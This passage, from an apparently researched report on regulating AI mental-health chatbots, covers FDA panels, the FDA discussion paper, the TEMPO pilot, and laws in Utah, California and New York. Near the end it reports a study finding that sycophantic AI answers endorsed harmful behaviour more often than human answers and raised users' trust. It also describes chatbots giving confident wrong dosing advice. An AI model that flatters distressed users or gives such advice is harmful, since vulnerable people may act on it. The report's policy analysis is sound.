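| No prescription, software diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest | All of that to a very high standard, with years of further research |
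| Prescription, patients aged 21 or under | Much riskier than for adults | Large paediatric trials, child specialists, limits on use and continuous clinician oversight |

Without a prescriber, patients lose the person who rules out other illnesses, and Goodman pointed out that depression is hard to diagnose even for an experienced clinician. Omer Liran, another psychiatrist, objected that the software would not call the emergency services if a patient might self-harm, and would leave the patient to seek help. Dorsey wanted several years of safety data from thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands might use a product sold without a prescription. Members also worried that poorer patients would end up with bots while others kept human therapists.

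Bhatt said the panel members were so concerned by the questions about children "that we don't know what to say", but acknowledged how unfair the lack of care for this age group is. The members wanted separate versions of the tools for different stages of development and special training for prescribers, and were strongly uncomfortable with children using the tools without a clinician involved.

This was expert judgement, not a finding that the tools do harm. Much of the caution came from a lack of evidence, and Liran tied the objection to "today's technology", which has improved considerably since. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, gave the panel a reason to be less strict. Many people already use unregulated LLMs for support, and Jacobson warned that rigid prescription-only rules were the wrong response. A patient who can't get a prescription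 may use ChatGPT instead. This weakens the case for requiring a prescriber, but Jacobson still wanted purpose-built tools to have human oversight and crisis pathways, which supports supervision.

### What the professional associations recommend

Vaile Wright advised the panel on behalf of the American Psychological Association, which represents psychologists, and Brooke Trainum did so for the American Psychiatric Association, whose members are doctors. Craven (2025) describes both talks in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*.

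Wright saw most promise in prescription products that deliver tested psychological treatments, and expected some to eventually use generative AI. Wright saw the difficulty in products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another, and therefore asked the FDA to modernise its rules on the gap between stated intent and actual use. Wright also wanted enforceable standards for every kind of mental-health tool, and a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those it permits under enforcement discretion, which means it has chosen not to enforce certain requirements against them. A therapist could then look up an app when a client asks about it.

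Trainum wanted clinicians to oversee high-risk tools and wanted tools that are too risky kept from the public, but did not think clinician supervision was enough. Doctors carry most of the liability when a tool fails, yet they usually can't inspect the model or its training data. The American Psychiatric Association therefore asked for standard labels covering model identifiers, validation studies, training data and known limitations, and wanted regulators to hold developers responsible for safety before their tools are sold. Trainum also told the panel that there was not yet high-quality evidence that generative AI is effective at delivering mental-health treatment.

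Later that month the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory warning people not to substitute chatbots or wellness apps for a qualified professional. Neither association's position rules out a supervised service. Both associations would treat the clinician as one safeguard among several. Trainum's complaint about liability gives psychiatrists good reason to refuse to supervise a product that nobody has independently tested.

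### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

Someone has to decide what such a test would involve. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers all medical devices that use generative AI, with mental health as only one possible use. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. On its web page for the paper, the FDA says it is not changing policy and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The FDA asks 26 questions in the paper, and comments were due by 19 October.

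#### The two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a product on two scales, with risk rising along both. The first measures how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second measures how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

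Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, repeats some of the agency's examples of low- and high-risk advice in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

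In the 2 a.m. conversation, asking how long the user has felt low would be non-directive and would probably do little harm, even if worded clumsily. Suggesting that the user restart the medication at half the dose would direct an action, with potentially severe consequences. The same chatbot could go from one to the other within three replies. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking how to treat conversations that become more directive as they go on. It is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals because patients are less able to judge an output, which was the first step in the argument for prior approval.

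Therapy is hard to place on the scale of independence, whose examples are software that informs someone, advises an action or takes one, such as ordering a drug. In talking therapy the conversation is the treatment, so even a reply that recommends nothing may help or harm the patient. The FDA would have to decide whether a supervised AI therapist gives information or acts under supervision, and that decision could change how much evidence its maker needs.

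#### Testing the software like a clinician

The case for having clinicians approve every reply was strongest when there was no reliable way to examine a model. The FDA's proposed competency assessment is an attempt at such an examination, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Trainee doctors sit exams, practise under supervision and face further checks later, but they aren't tested on every patient they might meet.

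The software's exam would be a set of benchmarks, standard tests that involve no patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might test, depending on the product. Three concern safety: whether the software recognises an emergency and escalates in time, whether it stays within its purpose when a user pushes it to go further, and whether it admits uncertainty. A product can fail by sending too many people to emergency care as well as too few. Four other elements cover clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions and communicating clearly. Two more concern whether results stay consistent when the tester rewords a message or when the patient has a different dialect or background. The last applies to software that carries out tasks in several steps.

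A good benchmark for the 2 a.m. message would therefore send it many times, in different wordings and at different points in a long conversation, and record how often the software asked about suicide and the medication. The FDA would want testers to examine the finished product, including its system prompt and automated checks, not just the base model.

Benchmarks can't show how real patients will respond, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

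1. running the software on records of real patients' messages;
2. running it alongside a live service while hiding its output from those giving care ("shadow deployment");
3. having actors play patients;
4. asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases;
5. running a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment works better for software that advises clinicians than for software that provides therapy, because patients can't respond to replies they don't see. For therapy software, the FDA would probably learn more from trials and from tests with actors playing patients.

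#### Less certainty before sale

The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" (the agency's words, quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026) in return for closer monitoring once a device is on the market. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians read a sample of real conversations, or checking whether performance declines.

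Innolitics strongly favours the trade, which would save its clients money, but its argument is reasonable. A study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Updates make monitoring more important, because the company that supplies the underlying model may change it without consulting the maker of the therapy product.

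Critics had already objected to the idea at the 2025 advisory meeting. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the panel that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that companies might use an authorisation to defend themselves when patients seek redress. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change constantly. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for devices before but has been reluctant to adopt it in practice.

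Monitoring detects frequent small failures much better than rare dangerous ones. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains advice that could kill someone. Clinicians who read 200 randomly chosen sessions a month would expect to find one about every four years. A monitoring plan for an AI therapist would need to include a deliberate search for dangerous replies, and tests before sale would still have to show that such replies were very rare.

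#### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants clear criteria and worked examples so that companies place similar products the same way. It prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", and it opposes treating a tool as riskier merely because patients use it. It also wants the scale of consequences to account for any human who reviews the output before it affects the patient's care, including that reviewer's qualifications.

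That last request would reward companies for supervision, which seems right if the supervision works. But it would also let a company lower its product's risk rating by hiring a reviewer who rarely reviews anything. The FDA could avoid this by giving credit only when a company has shown that its reviewers catch errors.

Other lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't help developers decide whether a product is a medical device, which is often the main question for a chatbot that talks about low mood.

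Formal policy may take years. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, but key guidance followed only several years later. In early November 2026, the FDA still planned to develop a policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Moen checked the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices on 29 September and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition (Moen, 2026, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*).

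### Unpacked and the TEMPO pilot

Patients can already receive AI therapy in a supervised service that the FDA has allowed without authorising the product. Limbic's Unpacked is an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by telephone to people on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for those aged 65 and over. Sessions are by appointment and last twenty minutes. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, patients need no smartphone or app and can also use Unpacked for check-ins at any hour.

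Two US government programmes make supervised AI treatment possible. Under ACCESS, which started in July 2026, Medicare makes recurring payments to providers who use technology to manage certain long-term conditions, including depression and anxiety. The FDA's companion pilot, TEMPO, lets manufacturers supply those providers with devices it has not yet authorised. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic was among the first companies selected for TEMPO and the first with an AI-led mental-health product.

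#### Who can take part

The pilot's rules exclude most people who currently seek support from chatbots. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency's permission covers a device only when a company offers it to, or through, a provider in ACCESS, so Limbic can't rely on TEMPO to sell Unpacked to a student or to an employer's health plan. The behavioural-health part of the pilot covers depression and anxiety, but not psychosis or bipolar disorder.

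The FDA also excludes any device with "potential for serious risk to patient health, safety, or welfare". Limbic's selection implies that the FDA did not place Unpacked in that category. The advisory panel took a more cautious view, and its members listed missed signs of self-harm among the substantial risks of a prescribed AI therapist. The clinician's involvement may explain part of the difference, because TEMPO admits only devices for use alongside "clinician-supervised outpatient treatment".

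#### What the clinician does

A patient may have two clinicians, the ACCESS provider and the referring doctor. The ACCESS provider manages the depression or anxiety and is responsible for the supervised treatment. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* adds that the provider should share care plans and updates with the referring doctor, and that Medicare pays that doctor a fee for helping to manage the case.

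This could work well for the 2 a.m. user. The patient could call for a check-in immediately, the provider could review the call, and the referring doctor, who may have prescribed the medication, could learn that the patient had stopped taking it. But the FDA's published terms for TEMPO do not specify how soon a clinician must respond to an alert, how many calls a clinician must review, or how many patients one clinician may supervise. A service could count as supervised if a nurse answers alerts all night or if a psychologist reads summaries on Fridays, even though these would offer this patient very different protection.

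#### What the FDA has and has not decided

The FDA has decided to admit Limbic to its TEMPO pilot on the basis of a reasonable expectation that the product could benefit patients. It has not found the product safe and effective, as it would have to do to authorise it. Companies in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale, along with some rules on informed consent and ethical review of research. The agency settles the exact terms with each manufacturer.

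In exchange, the FDA expects companies to collect data on real patients, to report harms and progress at intervals such as every six months, and eventually to apply for authorisation. Limbic can also offer a study in *Nature Medicine* as evidence. TEMPO thus accepts, on a small scale, less certainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards. The FDA plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, which limits the number of people at risk if its judgement proves wrong.

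State law may restrict Unpacked further. Limbic could not use Rhode Island's exemption for cleared tools or Vermont's easier rule for authorised ones, because enforcement discretion is neither clearance nor authorisation. The calls could still be lawful in Rhode Island if the patient had an established relationship with the provider. In Illinois, the ban on therapeutic communication by AI would apply even if a therapist supervised Unpacked.

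### The United Kingdom's rules

Limbic Care, another Limbic product, supports patients of NHS talking-therapy services and is a Class IIa medical device in the UK. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) groups devices by risk. Makers of ordinary Class I devices can themselves declare that their products meet the legal requirements, but a Class IIa device can't be sold until an independent organisation, called an approved body, has assessed the product and the maker's quality controls. Unpacked, by contrast, has reached Medicare patients before its full FDA review.

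The class doesn't determine how closely a clinician must watch the patient. A separate body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises the NHS on which treatments to use and how. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety, for use with support from a practitioner or therapist while the NHS gathered more evidence. Those were structured programmes, not LLMs, so the recommendation doesn't support using an AI therapist. But it shows that a health service can make human support part of the treatment it pays for, whereas the FDA's terms for TEMPO leave much of that support undefined.

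### Whether supervision would remain real

Critics fear that each patient would get less supervision as services grew. A clinician who spends 35 hours a week reviewing 1,000 patients has about two minutes for each, enough to read a short summary. With 5,000 patients, the clinician has 25 seconds for each, and the company can still truthfully tell patients that a clinician supervises their treatment.

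Liran raised this at the FDA's meeting, asking how regulators could stop companies from satisfying a "human in the loop" requirement with too few staff. Alerts don't fully solve the problem because, as Trainum told the same meeting, people often ignore frequent ones. A service that raises its alert threshold to avoid this will miss more patients like the 2 a.m. user.

Payment may add to the pressure. If a provider receives a recurring fee for managing a patient's condition, each extra patient brings in money and each extra hour of review costs money. Medicare partly addresses this by monitoring ACCESS providers' results and publishing them, adjusted for how ill their patients were, according to McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*. The published results should reveal a service whose patients do not improve, but they are much less likely to reveal one that misses a few suicidal patients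 among thousands who feel better.

Supporters of supervised services reply that even minimal supervision is better than none, which is what most users have. This argument is persuasive when the patient would otherwise use ChatGPT alone, but less so when they would otherwise have seen a therapist, or when their doctor stops asking about mood because a "supervised" service has taken over.

Regulators can define supervision precisely enough to enforce it. They could cap the number of patients per clinician, set a maximum time for answering an alert at night, and require clinicians to read a random sample of the conversations that triggered no alert. They could also have actors place test calls, mention stopping a medication, and check whether anyone calls back. These measures cost money, and a strict cap would give up some of the extra capacity that made supervision attractive. But a clinician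 with 300 patients could spend seven minutes a week on each and still treat far more people than by holding every session in person.

Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors step in when its app detects a problem, gave Liran much the same answer. Chick wanted the rules to require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and to hold licence holders accountable when they can't keep up. That would give clinicians a strong reason to turn patients away once they had too many, if their contracts with the company allowed it.

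## The case for use without a clinician when the product meets set conditions

People who hold the third view would let a company offer an AI support tool without a clinician's involvement, as long as the product meets certain conditions. Usually the product must tell users that it is software, respond properly when someone seems suicidal, and keep what people write private. Users would not need a prescription or an appointment, and a company that broke the conditions would face fines or lawsuits.

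### The argument from access

If a user's realistic alternative is no help at all, a tool can have obvious faults and still leave them better off. Most people would probably rather talk to a good therapist than to a chatbot, but someone on a four-month waiting list doesn't have that choice tonight. Purohit and Heuer (*A Conditional Companion*, 2026) compare such tools with Google Translate, which migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States relied on even when seeking medical help, although they often found its translations inaccurate.

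Readers may never notice that advice is bad, whereas a bad translation often becomes obvious when the other person looks puzzled. Bad advice can also be worse than none. A user who would otherwise have gone to sleep and rung a pharmacist in the morning is worse off if the tool gives them a confident wrong answer about a dose at 2 a.m. The tool is therefore much more clearly better than no help for everyday worries than for medication or suicidal thoughts.

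Supporters also argue that requiring a clinician takes the tool away from patients without giving them a clinician. Illinois can stop companies from offering AI therapy, but its Act doesn't train therapists or shorten waiting lists. Supervised services help somewhat because one clinician can look after several hundred patients, but a patient still has to find a service with an opening, and someone has to pay for it.

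Bans on AI therapy mostly leave general-purpose chatbots alone, so a person who loses a purpose-built app can still use ChatGPT. That makes a ban look less effective, but it also means that a new unsupervised therapy app should be compared with ChatGPT rather than with no support.

The last part of the argument is that a few conditions address the worst risks. Labelling prevents users from mistaking software for a person, a crisis protocol directs a suicidal user to a helpline, and privacy rules stop companies from selling what users disclose about their mental health to advertisers. A legislature can set these conditions without settling whether AI therapy works. They don't address ordinary bad advice, such as a wrong answer about stopping an antidepressant.

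### Evidence on unmet need and on what people do instead

Some survey evidence fits the argument well. In KFF's poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for their mental health, and fewer than half of all adults who had used it this way later followed up with a professional. Waits are long even where care is free. Purohit and Heuer cite a median wait of 45 days in the UK between referral and second contact with a service, with one patient in ten waiting more than 251 days.

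Other findings show that many users already have a clinician. McBain and colleagues found higher chatbot use among young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician than among those who hadn't. Some KFF respondents who never saw a professional may not have needed one. It is therefore safer to say that no help is the right comparison for many users than for most.

Some people who use a chatbot might otherwise seek help elsewhere. Of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed, one now asks ChatGPT before trying Google, another had friends but did not want to lean on them, and a third was hiding worries from a father with cancer. For people like these, an LLM may replace a web search or a difficult conversation with someone who cares about them. Losing the search probably matters little, but losing the conversation could matter a good deal. The third person, however,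 might never have had that conversation.

Supporters tend to be more confident than their evidence allows that restrictions push people towards general-purpose chatbots. Jacobson's warning to the FDA's panel rested on how many people already use unregulated LLMs, which is a reason to expect such a shift but doesn't measure it. The Pew and KFF polls don't measure it either, because each describes the whole country at one time. A proper test would compare, say, Illinois with a neighbouring state before and after August 2025, and ask former users of therapy apps what they had turned to. The prediction is plausible, since ChatGPT is free and already on many people's phones, but some users might go to a therapist, a friend or nobody.

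### What people with mental-health conditions say

Purohit and Heuer spent about an hour interviewing each of 20 UK adults who had used LLMs for their mental health. They recruited the participants, aged 21 to 62, through Prolific, an online panel of research volunteers. Reported diagnoses included depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. Eighteen used ChatGPT, and sixteen turned to an LLM for support at least once a day.

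The users valued the chatbot's availability most. One woman, facing a wait of four months or more, recalled that "at 2am I could just open ChatGPT and get something back." Several had told it things they withheld from a therapist or doctor because they did not expect it to judge them. Others liked typing at their own pace, or used it to break an anxious spiral into steps, much as CBT does.

They also thought LLMs had clear limits. Most of those who discussed crises said they would want a human if they were suicidal or in despair. Others said they would not use an LLM for a complicated problem between people.

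Purohit and Heuer report that participants wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a complete ban, which would cut off an important source of support. This finding deserves less weight than the rest because it is the researchers' summary, with no count of how many people opposed a ban and no quotation about bans. The quotations concern guidelines and routes to human help. One participant wanted guidelines because a suicidal person may lack the insight to accept that they need help. Another said it was very helpful that ChatGPT had told them to call their GP when they were very low.

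Some participants who used a chatbot without a clinician still wanted more clinical involvement than the third view requires. One suggested that a care provider could recommend the tool and review the conversations, which would make it a supervised service. Another wanted ChatGPT to tell their therapist how they were feeling.

The sample limits how far these findings generalize. All 20 participants had had therapy, and the researchers excluded anyone with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or certain other psychotic illnesses. All participants already used LLMs, so the study left out people who had tried one and stopped, or had decided against using one. One participant thought that "anybody who has not had therapy should not consult ChatGPT". That view is a problem for the access argument, which is strongest for people who have not had therapy. They may also be worse at recognizing when a problem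 is beyond what the tool can handle, since participants drew on their own therapy to judge its limits.

Purohit and Heuer themselves conclude that nobody should expect a person in distress to judge reliably whether a problem is mild enough for a chatbot. They want companies to provide safeguards, and regulators to demand clinical trials and monitoring comparable to those for drugs and medical devices. Those requirements would be much stricter than any of the state laws described below.

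### Utah's law

Utah has put much of this view into law. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, permits mental-health chatbots and sets rules for the companies that supply them. The act covers a product if its conversations resemble those with a licensed therapist and the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental-health condition. It exempts products that only give scripted output, such as guided meditations, and those that only match people with human therapists.

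Because the law refers to a reasonable person's belief, a company can't escape it just by avoiding the word "therapy". The law might even cover a general-purpose chatbot, given how many people use one to cope with anxiety, although the maker would surely dispute that. The law's definition of generative AI also includes the phrase "limited or no human oversight", so a service in which a clinician approves every reply probably falls outside these rules.

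#### Disclosure, data and advertising

The chatbot must state clearly that it is AI and not a human at three points:

- before a user can first use its features;
- at the start of a conversation, if the user has been away for more than seven days;
- whenever the user asks whether AI is involved.

Someone who chats with the app every evening might therefore see the notice only once. If the 2 a.m. user had opened the app the night before, the app would not remind them unless they asked.

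A supplier may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or anything users type. It may share health information that a provider requests with the user's consent, or that the user wants sent to a health plan. It may also share health information with a contractor if the chatbot needs this to function, as when an app runs on another company's LLM. Both companies must then follow federal health-privacy rules as though the supplier were a healthcare provider.

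The law lets the chatbot advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie. The supplier can't use what someone has typed to choose which products to advertise or to tailor how an advertisement looks. It also can't use those messages to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. That exception seems a poor one, because a company could apparently offer a paid upgrade in response to a message someone sends at 2 a.m. The law still lets the chatbot recommend a particular licensed professional.

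Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. It can also ask a court to order the supplier to stop the conduct and give up money earned from it.

#### The safety policy

Suppliers can also earn a legal defence by writing a safety policy, filing it with the state and following it. The policy has to state what the chatbot is for and what it can and can't do. It must also describe how the supplier:

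1. involves licensed mental-health therapists in development and review;
2. develops and monitors the chatbot in line with clinical best practice;
3. tests it before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist;
4. identifies foreseeable bad outcomes and harmful interactions;
5. lets users report harmful interactions;
6. assesses and responds to a risk of harm to users or others;
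7. records what it has done to prevent or reduce such harms;
8. responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
9. arranges regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy;
10. gives users instructions for safe use;
11. makes sure users understand that they are talking to AI;
12. makes sure they understand its purpose, capabilities and limitations;
13. puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement figures or profit;
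14. prevents discriminatory treatment;
15. complies with the privacy and consumer-protection rules.

The supplier must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data, how it handles user data, and its continuing work on accuracy and safety.

The third item is very demanding because Utah compares the tool with a licensed therapist, whereas supporters of unsupervised use usually compare it with no help. But the law gives no figure for the risk of ordinary therapy and no method for measuring it, so a supplier has to devise its own test. Reviews can be internal. The state must provide a way to file a policy, but the law does not require any official to judge whether the policy is good enough before the product goes on sale.

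Clinicians help build and review the chatbot, but none has to read a user's conversation or be available to take it over. The law doesn't specify how many therapists a supplier must involve or whether they can stop a release, so a supplier might comply by having one psychologist comment on a draft.

The defence is also narrow, applying only to actions under two provisions of Utah's licensing law that deal with unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations, including practising without a licence. It does not protect a company from a fine for hiding that its product is AI, and by its terms it does not protect against an injured user's negligence claim. The supplier must also show that it was following every part of its policy at the time. A company that fears being accused of practising therapy without a licence still has a good reason to write the policy, but a company willing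 to run that risk can skip both the policy and the pre-release testing that comes with it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes the law as part of Utah's "targeted and risk-based" approach to AI. That description is fair, but the provisions that most directly affect the safety of a chatbot's replies are voluntary.

### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

California and New York regulate chatbots that form relationships with users, whether or not anyone presents them as therapy. California's main law is SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). New York's is part of a budget bill, which the AI-law archive AGORA reproduces in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Neither law requires a clinician at any stage.

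| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Products covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue |
| Notice that it is AI | If a reasonable person would think it human; every three hours for users known to be minors | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours, for everyone |
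| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address such thoughts, and refer users to a crisis service |
| Reporting | Annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and for legal fees | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day; users get no right to sue |

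These laws partly close the gap that the therapy bans leave. California's definition could well include ChatGPT, because it depends on what a chatbot is capable of, and the exception for business tools covers only bots that people use for nothing else. New York's law is narrower. It covers only products that do all three things in the table, and it exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot therefore has a much better chance in New York of arguing that the law doesn't cover its product.

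The 2 a.m. user never mentions suicide, so a referral depends on whether the message still counts as an expression of suicidal thoughts. According to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, New York's law does not define an "expression" of self-harm or specify what makes a protocol reasonable beyond referring people to crisis services. A company could comply in both states with a system that responds only to explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, and this user would get no referral.

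Companies will have to report to California how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. They must measure such thoughts by "evidence-based methods", and the state will publish the data. The referral count will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that few users were at risk or that the software missed most of them, and a high number could mean careful detection or many false alarms. To distinguish these cases, the state would need to know how many at-risk users got no referral, which companies don't have to estimate.

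The right to sue may do more to change companies' behaviour. Someone with a real but modest injury can claim $1,000 per violation without proving a loss of that size, and the prospect of recovering legal fees makes it easier to find a lawyer. In New York, the same person can only complain to the attorney general, who may not act.

#### Adam's Law

California has since gone much further for children. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or behave in certain other harmful ways. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law,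 saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools."

Most of the new duties in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors will check compliance. Children will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, if that is safe, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

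The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from raising a health worry with a suitable adult. The chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Moen found no generative AI product with FDA authorisation for a mental-health condition, so few companies could use that exception today. California has therefore largely rejected unsupervised AI treatment for children while still allowing chatbots to talk with them.

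Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies can avoid checking ages if they give everyone the protections meant for children. Some adults may therefore get a more cautious chatbot too. Children or their parents can sue over actual harm. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, that right covers failures in crisis referral, parental notice, default settings and the prevention of harmful outputs.

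Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is normal for a California law, companies could drop those reminders six months before most of the new protections begin.

*Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records business groups' objections to an earlier draft. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the duties were too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network complained that start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. The second complaint has some merit on access grounds, because a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one with a better product.

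### How the FDA treats wellness products

Federal device law provides another route to unsupervised use. Since 2016 it has excluded software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that such software is not a medical device, whereas wellness products that aren't software depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion.

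The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, explains which claims qualify. A product may promise relaxation, stress management, better sleep or higher self-esteem without mentioning any illness. It may also mention a chronic condition, but only by claiming that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only where experts generally accept the link. The product must also be low risk.

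Two examples in the guidance are very close to therapy apps. The wellness policy excludes claims that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" but covers software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and that "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle.

Suppose a company builds an LLM app that leads users through CBT exercises. If its website promises to treat depression, the app is a medical device, and the company has to meet the FDA's requirements, which may include a clinical trial. If the company then changes the page to offer "daily support for stress and self-esteem" and removes the word "depression" from the app store listing, it has a good argument that the app needs no device review. The code is the same, and many of the same depressed people will download it. A competitor that describes the same software more candidly will find it harder and more expensive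 to bring to market.

Rewording a product's claims doesn't always settle whether it counts as a wellness product. The FDA expects everything a company tells customers to stay within the product's stated use. Under its guidance, a product also doesn't qualify if its "functionality" includes treatment guidance intended to direct medical management. An app that told the 2 a.m. user to restart the drug at half the dose would seem to fit that description, whatever the company claimed on its website. However, that exclusion appears in a passage about devices that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, and it also rules out references to specific diseases, which are allowed elsewhere in the guidance, so it is unclear how far the FDA would apply it to a chatbot.

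The low-risk test is no easier to apply. It excludes products that pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use a technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. An LLM that talks to suicidal people might belong in the last group, but the guidance includes no chatbot example. A company could also argue that the test is irrelevant, because the statutory exclusion for software depends on intended use and, as the guidance quotes it, has no separate risk condition.

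The FDA expressly says that qualifying as a wellness product does not show that a product is safe or effective. The wellness exemption also does not impose the conditions that supporters of unsupervised use propose, such as a crisis protocol and notice that the user is talking to AI. Those requirements have to come from the states, so the rules for a wellness chatbot depend largely on where its users live.

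### Whether disclosure makes advice safe

Critics object that telling people they are talking to software does not improve its advice. Someone using the product at 2 a.m. may know that the reply comes from an LLM and still follow its instructions about medication.

Knowing that a chatbot is AI also doesn't reliably make people wary of it. A participant in Purohit and Heuer's interviews, who clearly knew that ChatGPT was software, said, "I consider it a friend because I know it'll never lie to me." None of the 20 participants raised the problem of false statements by LLMs. The researchers think it would be surprising if none had encountered any, so some may have encountered them without noticing.

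Sycophancy is another problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than human answers did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to mend a quarrel. Users also came to trust such models more. Showing users a notice every three hours won't make the model's replies less sycophantic.

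Supporters can fairly reply that nobody expects disclosure to do this job. It exists to stop deception, and someone who believes that a human counsellor is reading their messages may wait for help that is never coming. Other rules have to deal with the quality of replies. Supporters can add that people already take unchecked advice from friends, internet forums and self-help books, and no state makes a clinician approve those. (A book, admittedly, can't respond to a frightened message with a plausible new dose.)

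The reply is sound, but it commits supporters to rules about what a chatbot may say, and most state rules for adults are weak on this. New York and California require a notice and a response to suicidal thoughts, but neither requirement addresses a wrong answer about an antidepressant. Adam's Law places more limits on what a chatbot may say, but only for children. Utah describes the most relevant safeguard, testing before release to compare the product's risk with that of ordinary therapy, but does not require it.

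A stronger version of the third view would require that testing for any product that a reasonable person would use to manage a mental-health condition, and would have someone other than the company do it. The tests would include messages like the one at 2 a.m. The cost would make some small companies give up. But a company would pay for the tests once per version, while the cost of clinicians rises with every user, so the tool could stay cheap enough for the people the access argument is about.

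## The rules AI companies set for mental-health use

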